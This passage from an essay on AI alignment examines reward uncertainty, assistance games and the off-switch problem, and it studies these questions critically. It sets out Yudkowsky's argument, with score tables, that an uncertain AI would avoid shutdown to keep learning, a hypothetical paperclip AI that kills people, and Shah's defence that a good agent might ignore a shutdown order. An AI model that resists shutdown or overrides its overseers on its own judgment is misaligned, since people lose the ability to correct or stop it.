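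The study had only two raters, but few people would dispute their verdict on the itch-scratching. A designer model for these rewards would have to describe a language model, a search procedure and a benchmark, as well as what the people who set them up had in mind. Ordinary behaviour is no easier to interpret. Spizzirri points out that someone who picks an option may be acting on a deep conviction or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. Alexander spent the day of his post writing and rewriting it while frowning and cursing at his keyboard, and he asks whether that should count as his preference.

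### Fully updated deference

These mistakes would matter less if people could switch off any agent that made them. Proponents of uncertain agents suggest that people could, because an agent that doubts its own reward has a reason to accept shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Problem of fully updated deference* that this reason disappears once the agent can learn for itself. The article appeared on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas.

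He imagines an AI with three candidate rewards, each with a probability of one third. It starts to pursue the first, and then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes that people roughly know what they want, so it concludes that the first candidate was wrong. The second and third now have a probability of one half each. Suppose that what is good under one is bad under the other, and that no compromise between them works well. With some invented scores, the AI's options might look like this:

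| The agent's choice | Score if the second candidate is true | Score if the third is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now on the second candidate | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is true, then act | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the AI could only act now or shut down, it would shut down. The humans are less capable, so they would score only 60 where the AI could score 90, but they would be working on the right thing. Proponents make this argument, and Yudkowsky accepts it for the case where those are the only two options. But the AI can also stay on, watch people or ask them questions until it knows which candidate is true, and then act. That scores 90, so the AI would choose this over shutting down.

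The AI doesn't have to be sure its research will succeed. If it thinks it will identify the right candidate with probability p, and otherwise acts on the wrong one, the third option is worth 90p − 10(1 − p), or 100p − 10. This is more than 60 whenever p is above 0.7. A more capable agent will usually have better reason to expect success, so on these numbers greater ability makes it less willing to be switched off.

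The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the human in that game is the robot's only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

Designers might try to block the third option by making the AI believe that it can't learn which candidate is true. Yudkowsky answers that this also removes the reason to shut down. The AI expected 60 from shutdown because it thought people's behaviour follows the true reward, in which case it can learn the true reward by watching them. If their behaviour has nothing to do with the true reward, the AI has no reason to think that people would do well without it.

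The AI eventually stops learning about its reward, either because it becomes sure of one or because it decides that the remaining evidence isn't worth collecting. It then averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a single fixed reward, which Yudkowsky calls T. For a given body of evidence, the prior, the reward space and the designer model determine T. If they were wrong, T may be far from what people want. If the AI can foresee that it will end up preferring to carry on without interference, it has a reason to protect itself even before it stops learning.

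Alexander illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI learns from people, but it can't learn that they don't want the paperclips, because it has no uncertainty about that.

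The programmers would have the same trouble if they tried to repair the prior. An AI with a different prior would end up pursuing something other than T, and the present AI expects that to be worse by its own standards. The present AI therefore has a reason to resist the repair, just as a literal agent has a reason to resist a new reward.

### Whether the prior is the real fault

Ivan Vendrov, who defends reward uncertainty, thinks this argument misidentifies the problem. In Yudkowsky's example the AI gives people's true values a probability of zero, and nobody who favours reward uncertainty would design it that way. Vendrov instead includes the true values among the candidates and asks whether the AI is right that shutdown would be bad for people. If it can get them 90 instead of 60, measured by what they actually want, then refusing to shut down helps them, and their attempt to stop it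 was a mistake. If it is wrong, designers should look for the cause of its false belief in a bad prior, an error in the code, or a training process that rewards effective action more than accurate belief.

Russell gave a similar answer when Alexander asked him about the argument. He said that an AI could be certain of something so terrible only if its prior had ruled out everything else, and that this had little to do with off switches. He also defended slightly wrong priors. If the agent ends up with a reward 0.1% different from the true one, and people therefore get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, that is probably far more than they would manage unaided. Yudkowsky replied that the error would be much larger. He expects any rule that people currently know how to write to end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.

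Vendrov is right that the AI in the example resists because it has learned a wrong reward, and that it could do so only because of what its designers gave it. But people want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake they don't know about, and a bad prior is that kind of mistake. On Vendrov's account, an uncertain agent accepts shutdown when its model is sound and shutdown would do some good. When its model is unsound, it may refuse, as Carey showed with small formal examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). So the reply defends reward uncertainty as a way of learning what people want, but not as a backup for when that learning goes wrong. Vendrov isn't sure whether the approach is progress or replaces a hard problem with an impossible one.

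### When moving up a level is progress

Yudkowsky concedes a point against premise 5 in his own article: a program that would arrive at human values after seeing all the evidence could plausibly be much shorter than one that fully describes those values. In his exchange with Russell, he called this almost certain. People can teach a child a language without being able to write out its whole grammar, and a short program for learning values could likewise leave most of the detail to be learned from the evidence.

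Russell defended the move with an analogy. Suppose someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. If you write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct, you have also moved the problem up a level, but nobody would say you had achieved nothing. He thinks the complaint that this only postpones the problem would apply to all of computer science.

The analogy refutes the general claim that moving up a level never helps. It is less convincing when applied to learning human values, because mathematicians know exactly what a square root is. They can prove that the algorithm works and check any answer by multiplying it by itself. Nobody has a definition of human values to prove a learning rule against. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that people had quickly found fatal flaws in every formal proposal for such a rule. A short rule can also be very hard to find, and one wrong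 line in it may do as much damage as a long list of wrong rewards.

Moving up a level is progress, then, if the new things people have to write are easier to get right than the reward, or if mistakes in them do less harm. The probabilities in the prior pass this test. Rob recovered from giving the true reward only a 1% chance, while a literal agent can't recover from any mistake, so premise 5 is false of these probabilities. The reward space does less well because, although designers can make it very large and including the right reward is easier than identifying it, they get no warning if they leave it out. The designer model does worst because it has to describe how real people and their software make mistakes, and if it is wrong, the evidence that should have corrected Rob misleads it.

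Designers can improve all three by testing them before the agent has any power. Alice could run Rob's inference in a dozen gardens, check its conclusions about the grass, and change the model if they are wrong, since Rob can't yet resist being edited. This works because she knows the right answer for a garden. If the agent is far smarter than she is, she can still test its inference on questions she knows how to answer, but she is building it largely for questions she can't.

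## The view that reward inference states the problem without solving it

Some researchers accept most of the sceptics' argument and still value assistance games. They think an assistance game describes the agent people should want, but not how to build it. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group Russell founded, calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He considers coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, the same kind of poetry in English.

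If the reward space and the designer model in an assistance game are both exactly right, Shah expects the agent to do many of the things people want from a corrigible agent, one that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. But nobody knows how to get both exactly right, so he doesn't count assistance games as a solution to alignment.

A clear statement of a problem is still useful. When Vendrov discussed alignment with AI researchers, he found it very helpful to point to a precise mathematical object instead of a cluster of blog posts. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, suggests that critics could treat the assistance game as a restatement of the problem and compare it with other statements instead of with methods for solving the problem.

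Vendrov doubts whether reward uncertainty is progress, because restating a problem helps only if the new version is easier to solve. For Rob in the garden, the new version is probably harder, since fully describing how Alice's wishes lead to her behaviour is much harder than writing a sensible penalty for grass. The two versions are closer in difficulty for an agent that might do almost anything, because its designers would otherwise need to write a reward that is right almost everywhere. Either way, on Shah's view, the assistance game can explain what designers should aim for, but it isn't a reason to expect any actual agent to be safe.

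### Why a good agent might refuse to shut down

Shah isn't troubled by the charge that an agent in an assistance game may refuse to be switched off. He imagines a toddler who angrily wishes its parents were dead. Parents who cared only about the toddler's good wouldn't kill themselves, because their deaths would be terrible for the toddler. Similarly, an agent that knew what people wanted might ignore an order they would regret.

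Shah gives a similar answer to the complaint that such an agent ends up with a fixed reward. An agent with a correct model would first have collected the information that a hand-written reward lacks, and he thinks it would have good reason to take its time.

Rohin Shah made a related point in his newsletter review of *Human Compatible*. An agent that disabled its off switch to keep learning might only watch Alice until it understood why she had wanted to turn it off. Shah doesn't think this is great, but he calls it "hardly a catastrophic outcome". The outcome would be really bad only if the agent became confident in the wrong reward.

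The toddler comparison works because everyone knows the parents love the child and understand the world better than it does. Alice doesn't know this about her agent. If it refuses to shut down, it may be acting like a good parent or like Alexander's paperclip maker, and she may not be able to tell which.

Suppose, as in Yudkowsky's example, that people get 60 if they shut the agent down and 90 if an agent with a correct model carries on. Suppose also that they get −1,000 if an agent with a wrong model carries on, and that nine agents in ten have a correct model. An agent that always refuses to shut down then gives people −19 on average (0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 1,000), while one that always obeys gives them 60. Refusing is better only if more than about 97% of agents have a correct model. That threshold would be higher if Alice mostly tried to shut the agent down when something had gone wrong.

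So Shah's defence applies to the ideal agent, and anyone who accepts it for a real agent gives up the off switch as a separate safeguard. Shah agrees that this is bad for safety margins, which is part of why he suspects that assistance games have narrow margins.

### How narrow the margin might be

The worry about margins is that a slightly wrong model of the designer could lead the agent to a slightly wrong reward, which could be catastrophic if a small change to people's values removes most of what makes them worth having. Shah isn't sure about the first step. He doubts it is easy to get the model so wrong that the agent concludes people don't mind being murdered, because there is so much evidence that they do.

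A commenter replied that this depends on the kind of evidence. If the agent learns only from what people do in pursuit of their goals, it must infer how they rank distant futures from actions that only slightly affect those futures. The exponential rule from Alice's formula handles this badly. Suppose a utopia is worth 1,000 points more to Alice than a world of slaves, and her best action today would raise the chance of the utopia by one in a billion. She would gain a millionth of a point on average. With β at 1, the rule predicts that she is only 1.000001 times as likely to take that action as one with no effect on the future.

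If some habit makes her 1% less likely to do it, the habit affects her behaviour about ten thousand times as much as her preference for the utopia does. An agent whose model of the designer leaves out the habit will take her inaction as evidence that she prefers the world of slaves.

Shah agrees that the exponential rule would work badly if an agent applied it to something like muscle movements. But he expects any realistic agent to also learn from what people say, and people can tell it that slavery is terrible. Designers would still need a model of when to believe people, because people don't always mean what they say and, as the commenter pointed out, words are vague. Shah thinks enough work on the designer model could plausibly lead to acceptable results.

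This reply is convincing about murder and slavery, where almost everyone would give the agent the same answer, but less convincing about outcomes that people have never discussed or can't judge.

Proponents of reward inference worry about the designer model too. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the inverse reward design paper, said she was obsessed with misspecified models of people. Shah says that if narrow margins were the only difficulty, he would want a large part of the field to pursue assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins. He works on other things mainly because he expects engineers to produce powerful AI by scaling up deep learning, without writing the agent's reasoning themselves.

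### What Russell's own colleagues thought

Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student at Russell's centre (CHAI) with Russell as one of his advisers, estimated in a reply to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that fewer than half of the people there worked specifically on the safety of very capable AI. Of those, perhaps three quarters worked on learning human values in some form and perhaps a quarter on assistance games. By these rough figures, fewer than one in eight of the centre's researchers worked on assistance games, though outsiders often treat them as its shared programme.

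Chan was not among them, partly because of Yudkowsky's objections. He agreed with both Russell and Yudkowsky that it is easier to have a machine learn human values than to write them down. He also agreed with Russell that people want an off switch because they expect to get more of what they want if they can stop an agent that is about to do the wrong thing. But he thought the off-switch game explained that wish, and didn't think anyone should program the game into a machine.

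He had two reasons. First, researchers had no good way to calculate explicit probabilities for the kinds of task that the best AI systems perform, and he thought powerful AI would very likely arrive before they found one. Second, he thought the margin for error was very thin. He expected that an agent given almost any prior and updating rule that people know how to write would quickly stop deferring to them. He wanted methods that keep an agent correctable even when its designers have got it "a fair bit wrong".

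Another student's informal survey found that two thirds of CHAI's graduate students agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in this debate. The survey shows that people who knew the approach well had serious doubts about it, though it doesn't establish who is right. Chan blamed some of the disagreement on the two sides talking past each other. He said Russell's views were more nuanced than the published exchange suggests, and that Russell had thought a lot about how to keep an AI correctable throughout its life.

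Chan's position means he has to find another source of corrigibility. If the agent has to accept correction when its model of people is wrong, its reason for doing so can't come from that model.

### A best guess that only has to keep up

Christiano attributes a more hopeful view to Russell. Christiano had asked whether anyone could work out what a person wants, even with unlimited data about what that person would do. As Christiano understood him in conversation, Russell accepted that this might be too hard to solve completely, but thought cognitive science might keep up with AI. Designers would then always have a model of people good enough for the AI of the day, and would be content for that AI to act on their current best guess about human values.

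This account is second-hand, but some of Russell's own statements fit it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell notes that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess wanted to lose. The machine therefore has to account for how people actually think, which Russell lists as an open research problem. According to Shah's review, *Human Compatible* calls on AI researchers, psychologists and neuroscientists to work out together how preferences lead to behaviour. Russell's reply to Alexander, that a reward 0.1% off would still serve people better than their own efforts, also shows that he would accept a good approximation.

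*Human Compatible* also proposes a way to improve the best guess. The agent starts with a fairly simple set of candidate rewards and adds more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle, but he worries that it might take too much computation and that it doesn't deal with preferences that change over time.

None of these statements includes the claim that the science will keep pace with AI. Russell wrote in the 2022 essay that general-purpose AI wasn't close and would need conceptual breakthroughs. That delay would have given cognitive scientists more time. Christiano found the idea mostly plausible only if it had to work for a brief period, or if AI did most of the cognitive science.

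AI progress has since sped up. The most detailed evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

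The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the central figure is right and cognitive science does not speed up, cognitive scientists will have half as long to prepare for each new level of AI ability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

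Anyone who relies on keeping pace with AI progress also has to predict how fast it will be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not surprised by the findings but notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether AI could speed up the science of people

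The natural reply is that AI will also speed up cognitive science. Vendrov thinks good enough value learning would provide more time, and might even be decisive when combined with automated alignment research. Ideally, Shah would have designers use an AI's own abilities to build a better model of the designer while they can still turn the AI off.

Cotra's simple model of AI research gives a rough test of this hope. It gives researchers' labour and their experiments equal weight, so doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour if the experiments don't speed up. She guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The same gain for cognitive scientists, with no more experiments than before, would make their science about 3.2 times as fast, more than enough to match a doubling in AI. But studies of people may deserve more than half the weight, because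 children take years to grow up and people take years to find out whether they regret a decision. If the studies had nine tenths of the weight, the same tenfold gain would make the science only about 1.3 times as fast, too slow to match that doubling.

The comparison may also overrate cognitive science, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An AI can check its predictions of what Alice will do, but, as with the expert driver, good predictions don't show that it has her values right.

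Even if the science keeps up, each improvement in the designer model has to reach agents that are already running on the old one. If Yudkowsky is right, an agent that has finished learning under the old model will expect the new one to make things worse. This kind of stopgap therefore needs agents that accept a replacement model even when their current model implies they shouldn't, which is the kind of corrigibility Chan was looking for.

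## What an agent infers about situations its designer never imagined

Even with a perfect model of its designer, an agent could not learn from her reward function how to treat things that were missing from training. Suppose cognitive scientists could tell Rob exactly how Alice writes rewards, including her habits and mistakes. Rob could then infer everything her proxy implies about dirt and grass. It would still learn nothing about lava if the training garden had none, because no reward she might have written would have changed how Rob treated lava there. The inferring agents in Lavaland avoided the lava because of a prior and a planning rule that the researchers had chosen.

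### Why the weight of an unseen feature cancels out

Suppose some feature has the same total, c, on every route Rob could take in the training world. For lava in a garden without lava, c is zero. Let u be the true weight of this feature, w the true weights of all the others, and F the totals of those other features for the behaviour that a proxy produces. The behaviour then scores w·F + uc, and Alice's formula becomes

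P(proxy | w, u) = exp(β(w·F + uc)) / [the sum, over every proxy she could have written, of exp(β(w·F′ + uc))]

where F′ stands for the totals that each of those proxies would have produced. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so exp(βuc) multiplies the top line and every term of the sum below it. It therefore cancels:

P(proxy | w, u) = exp(β w·F) / [the sum, over every proxy she could have written, of exp(β w·F′)]

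The likelihood no longer contains u. When Rob multiplies it by the prior, which is P(w) × P(u | w), only the part about w changes:

P(u | w, proxy) = P(u | w)

Given the other weights, Rob's posterior for the unseen feature's weight equals his prior. After the cancellation, β multiplies only the familiar features, so the result holds whether Rob thinks Alice is a hopeless designer or a perfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove that adding a constant to the features in the training world leaves the posterior unchanged.

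The result holds even if Alice did think of lava. If she had typed −100 for it, Rob would have walked through the training garden the same way and reached the same posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend the formula to work this way.

Features that always move together cause a similar problem. If two sensors give the same reading r everywhere in training, and their true weights are a and b, the score is (a + b)r. Rob can become sure of the sum a + b, but it can only use its prior to divide that sum between the sensors. The division affects the score once the sensors give different readings.

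More training worlds help only if the feature varies between the options within at least one of them. If it rains on every route in one world and on none in another, every route within a world has the same total for rain, so its weight cancels in both. Designers can still cover many features by spreading them over several worlds. Ratner and colleagues varied how many of five terrains each training map contained, and found that writing a separate reward for each map helped most when a map contained three or four. They also found that people took longer on maps where few rewards produced the right route, but that these maps led to better behaviour on new ones.

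If a feature varies only slightly between the available behaviours, a proxy provides only slight evidence about that feature's weight. When the feature's total differs by at most d between behaviours, changing its weight by Δ changes the likelihood by a factor of at most exp(βdΔ). With β at 1, d at 0.01 and two candidate weights 20 points apart, one proxy can move even odds to 55:45 at most. A larger β, which assumes Alice is more skilled, makes the same small difference stronger evidence. If d is zero, the proxy provides no evidence about the weight, whatever the value of β.

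### One new route and two priors

Suppose Rob knows a route worth 5 to Alice. It also finds a shorter one over newly laid tiles, which the training garden didn't have. Counting only its familiar features, the shorter route is worth 6. Rob doesn't know whether the tiles add 10 to that, perhaps because Alice laid them for robots to use, or subtract 10, perhaps because they are still setting.

| Rob's prior probability that the tiles are worth −10 | Expected value of the tiled route | Value in the worst case |
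|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.8 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −4 |

If Rob maximises expected reward, it takes the tiles when the probability of −10 is 0.5 and keeps to the known route when it is 0.6. At 0.55, the two choices have equal expected reward. Nothing Alice did in the training garden favours one of these priors over another, because they all make her proxy equally probable. If Rob were unsure which prior is right and gave half its belief to 0.5 and half to 0.6, her proxy wouldn't change that split. Rob's overall probability of −10 would be 0.55, so it would have no reason to prefer either route.

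In an earlier example, Rob recovered from giving the true reward only a 1% chance, because each piece of evidence was twice as likely under the true reward as under its rival. For the tiles, every piece of evidence from training is equally likely under both weights, so no amount of it would change the odds.

This matters for the claim that a prior is easier to write than a reward. When a feature is missing from training, an agent that maximises expected reward treats the average of its prior for that feature as the feature's weight in the reward. At 0.5, Rob behaves as if Alice had written 0 for the tiles, and at 0.6 as if she had written −2. The sceptics are therefore right that, for such an agent and such features, writing the prior amounts to writing the reward, and training can't correct either one.

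### Why a more capable agent is more exposed

Rob compares two routes, but a far more capable agent could compare thousands of plans, many involving materials, methods or organisations that its training world never contained. The prior will lead to wrong reward estimates for some of these plans, and a search for high expected reward picks out the ones whose estimates are too high.

Suppose every unfamiliar plan is worth nothing to Alice, but the prior's estimate of each one has a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Rob takes an unfamiliar plan whenever at least one estimate exceeds the known route's 5 points, and the chance that he does so rises quickly with the number of unfamiliar plans.

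| Unfamiliar plans Rob can find | Chance that Rob abandons the known route |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The prior is no worse in the last row than in the first. Rob has only found more places where the prior could be wrong, and has given up 5 points for no benefit.

An agent with a well-calibrated prior wouldn't have this problem, since plans it expected to be worth 6 would be worth 6 on average, however many it searched. But designers can check calibration only on features they know how to test. A capable agent also knows more about the world, so it may predict correctly that lava melts robots or that wet tiles crack. That helps if it already knows how much Alice minds melted robots and cracked tiles. If a plan leads to something nobody has had reason to want or fear, predicting it more accurately doesn't help the agent work out its value.

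### Planning for the worst case

Proponents can give Rob a planning rule other than maximising the average. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) show how much the rule can matter, using a small grid in which an agent knows the reward of every tile except one. They gave that tile's reward a prior with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, then showed the agent one demonstration, which left open whether to cross the tile or go around it. An agent that planned with the average crossed, because it valued crossing at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. When the researchers subtracted two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

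A planner that considers only the worst case values Rob's tiled route at −4 in every row of the table, so it always keeps to the known route. The choice between 0.5 and 0.6, which no evidence could settle, no longer affects which route it takes. But designers have to make other choices to set up such a planner, and the training evidence doesn't settle those either.

An agent that plans for the worst case can judge a whole route at once or each step separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior and tried both. Suppose a route crosses one tile and one square of gravel. Under one candidate, the tile is worth +10 and the gravel −10, and under the other, the values are reversed. If the agent judges the whole route at once, the route scores 0 under either candidate. If it uses the worst candidate for each square, the route scores −20, which is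 not its total under either candidate.

Judging step by step proved much more robust in their tests, and they suspect that sampling was the reason. A planner that judges whole routes can account for everything wrong with a route only if a single sampled candidate includes it all. If a route crosses five unfamiliar surfaces, each with an even chance of being bad in any one sample, ten samples have only a 27% chance of including one in which all five are bad. But there is a 99.5% chance that every surface is bad in at least one of the ten samples, which is all that judging step by step requires.

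Worst-case planners also need a baseline, a zero point from which to measure rewards. Adding a constant to every plan's score under one candidate reward can change which candidate counts as the worst case, although it doesn't change which plan scores highest under that candidate or affect a planner that averages. Suppose plan A is worth 8 under one candidate and 1 under another, while plan B is worth 3 and 2. If A is the baseline, B's worst score is −5, so the planner chooses A. If B is the baseline, A's worst score is −1, so the planner chooses B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a planner keeps to the baseline unless the alternative is better under every candidate.

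The researchers tried three baselines. Measuring from the starting square makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Measuring from the average features of its training behaviour makes it look for routes like the ones it took in training. The third baseline compares each route with all the others on the map. The training baseline worked best, and they think this is because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best baseline to depend on the situation.

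That seriously limits an agent whose designers want something new from it, since the agent may have no plan that resembles its training. Staying put can also be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway. The planner can fall back on a safe option only if somebody already knows which option is safe.

The worst case also depends on which rewards the prior allows. If Alice's colleagues had assumed that no surface could be worth less than −0.5, the tiled route would score 5.5 at worst and even the most cautious Rob would take it. Worst-case planning shifts the emphasis from the probabilities to the range. In practice the probabilities still have some effect, because the planner works with samples. If the weight of −10 has a probability of 1%, a planner that draws ten samples will miss it about nine times in ten.

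"Worst" can also be defined in more than one way. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider cases where the feedback leaves a set of rewards equally plausible. For planning problems, they measure loss as the gap between what the agent achieves and what the best plan would have achieved under the same reward, and they choose the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. If the tiles are good, keeping to the known route loses Alice 11 points (16 − 5). If they are bad, taking them loses her 9 (5 + 4). A Rob that followed this rule and had to pick one route would therefore take the tiles, whereas the planner that looked at the worst score refused them. If Rob could randomize between the routes, it would take the tiles 55% of the time and limit the largest expected loss to 4.95.

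Lazzati and Metelli treat the remaining loss as a measure of how incompletely the feedback specifies the task. They conclude that when this loss is too large, designers have to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

### What caution costs

The worst-case planner avoids the tiles even in the first row of the table, where Rob is 99% sure they are good and expects 15.8 points from them. This is the pot-of-gold problem from Lavaland. A garden robot loses little by avoiding everything unfamiliar, but an agent built to find plans its designers couldn't have thought of loses much more, because those plans are likely to have unfamiliar features.

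Bajgar and colleagues measured the loss in performance on 100 random grids of 64 squares. Their demonstrations covered at most 25 squares, so the agents were unsure about much of each grid. The cautious agents maximised their average score over the worst tenth of the posterior. The table shows results for the slower of the two main methods, which samples from the true posterior. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best behaviour under the true reward.

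| Policy | Score under the true reward | Average score over the posterior | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best under the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution barely lowered the true reward here. The tradeoff was worse with the researchers' faster method, where caution lowered the agent's average score over the posterior by 16.8 points and raised its score in the worst tenth by 0.7. The last row shows how much reward an agent loses by avoiding the unfamiliar. The best policy did not specifically avoid squares the agents were unsure about, so it scored poorly over the posterior, especially in the worst tenth.

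The agents that maximised the average did well partly because their prior was right. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same distribution they gave the agents as a prior, which nobody could do for a real designer's wishes.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let designers choose a point between the two extremes. Their agent maximises

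λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average score over the worst few per cent of cases)

where λ runs from 0 for full caution to 1 for none. For the tiles at even odds, this comes to 6λ − 4(1 − λ), or 10λ − 4, so Rob takes them only if λ is above 0.9. Brown and colleagues suggest matching the caution to the stakes. A car that meets a strange object on the road should treat it as a hazard, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner needn't worry so much about a strange pattern on the floor. This is sensible when people know the stakes. Someone who sets λ for an agent with unfamiliar options has to guess how bad those options could be, which is the same thing the prior was meant to say.

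Full caution didn't produce consistent behaviour in the tests. Agents saw a demonstration that kept to white squares, which suggested that red squares were worse but not by how much. With λ at 0, an agent that judged routes by their total score took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might lower the score too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. An agent that judged routes by how they compared with the demonstration avoided red squares.

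Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Liampas (2023) tested this rule in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* and found that very cautious robots tended to stay near where they started, a problem called "blindness to success". Liampas warns that a large enough penalty could make an agent prefer a harmful action with a certain result to a good one with an uncertain result. For example, the variance for Rob's tiled route is 100 at even odds, so with a multiplier of 1 the route scores 6 − 100 = −94. If the known route were closed, Rob would choose a plan certain to lose Alice 50 points over the tiled route.

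### Linking new features to familiar ones

In the derivation, the posterior for an unseen weight equals its prior *given the other weights*. A better reply is therefore that if the prior links the new weight to familiar ones, whatever Rob learns about those also changes its view of the new one. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show in general terms how data can inform a quantity the data don't identify directly, if the prior connects it to quantities the data do identify.

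Suppose Rob thinks there is an even chance that Alice cares about wear and tear. If she does, the tiles have a 90% chance of being worth −10. If she doesn't, the chance is 10%, so before training the tiles are as likely to be bad as good. Her proxy then keeps Rob off the grass, which makes Rob 95% sure that she cares. The probability that the tiles are bad rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The expected value of the tiled route falls from 6 to −1.2, and Rob avoids the tiles even though it has never seen one.

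People generalise in this way all the time, and it is probably the best answer to the cancellation result. It works especially well if the features describe effects instead of surface properties. A robot that records terrain types has no learned value for lava when it first encounters it, but one that records damage to itself can use what it has learned about how much its owner minds that damage.

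The link still comes from the designer. If she had swapped the 90% and the 10%, the same proxy would have made Rob 86% sure that the tiles were good, and the route would be worth 13.2. The training garden had no tiles, so nothing there could show which link was right.

Programmers often write such links as a measure of similarity, so that similar situations get similar rewards. Bajgar and colleagues let the agent adjust this measure as it learned in a simulated moon lander and motorway, but fixed it in advance for two Atari games. The prior for Pong relied almost entirely on how small patches of the screen looked and moved. They used a different mixture for Space Invaders because its enemies are more spread out.

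A similarity measure that suits one world can mislead in another. On the Lavaland maps, a prior based on colour similarity would connect the red lava more strongly with the yellow targets than with the green grass, because pure red is closer to pure yellow than to pure green on a screen. To avoid that, a designer would need to know which similarities matter for things she hasn't thought of.

### Asking the designer

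Rob could also ask Alice questions, using the active inverse reward design method that Mindermann and colleagues developed. Instead of waiting for Alice to write one proxy, Rob offers her a few rewards at a time and asks which would lead to the best behaviour in the training world. It picks the question it expects to learn most from. To estimate this, it takes its uncertainty about her answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction keeps it from asking questions that even Alice would answer more or less at random.

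In the flight-shopping example, the traveller forgot to penalise overnight flights. The agent asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would rather take the $7 nonstop than either, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Small questions like this can uncover her whole ranking of the proxy rewards, which is much more informative than learning only her favourite. With ten proxies, there are 10 possible favourites but more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

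They tested the method on the flight task and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, usually with a million candidate rewards, and measured how well the agent did in 100 new environments. Asking small questions, even random ones, worked better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and choosing the questions well improved the results further. However, the answers came from a simulated designer, who made mistakes in exactly the way the agent's model of her assumed.

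The training world included overnight flights, even though the traveller's proxy gave little information about them. Lava is a harder case because it was missing from training. Every reward the agent could offer her leads to behaviour that involves no lava, so the cancellation applies to each answer as it did to the original proxy. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from training, and they suggest designing new training environments to deal with this.

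*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot look for an environment where the designer's answer would tell it the most about what she wants, which is often one where the current reward fails. The robot then asks her to write a reward that works there. In a simplified task where a car has to merge into another lane, this method improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than other ways of choosing what to test. But the robot picks from a large set of environments that people supply, such as recorded traffic or a simulator, so it can't suggest a garden with lava if its simulator has no lava. He and Dragan note that if the real world differs drastically from that set, the robot may still fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

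Liampas avoids this by collecting questions from the world where the agent is already working. The agent stores the environments it meets until it has a batch, asks the designer about all of them, updates its posterior and starts the next batch. It plans cautiously while it is still unsure. With every feature present from the start, the best version needed 10 answers to find the true reward, one for each environment in its first batch. The single-environment method came close after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true reward.

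In a harder test, Liampas switched on new features with each batch, and the agent reached the best possible behaviour after about 40 answers. This is the most direct experimental response to the cancellation result, because the agent learned about features that its earlier training had lacked. It could learn about them because the simulated designer was a program with access to the true reward, including the new features. Liampas points out that a real person wouldn't know the true reward and would find it hard to judge a reward from its weights.

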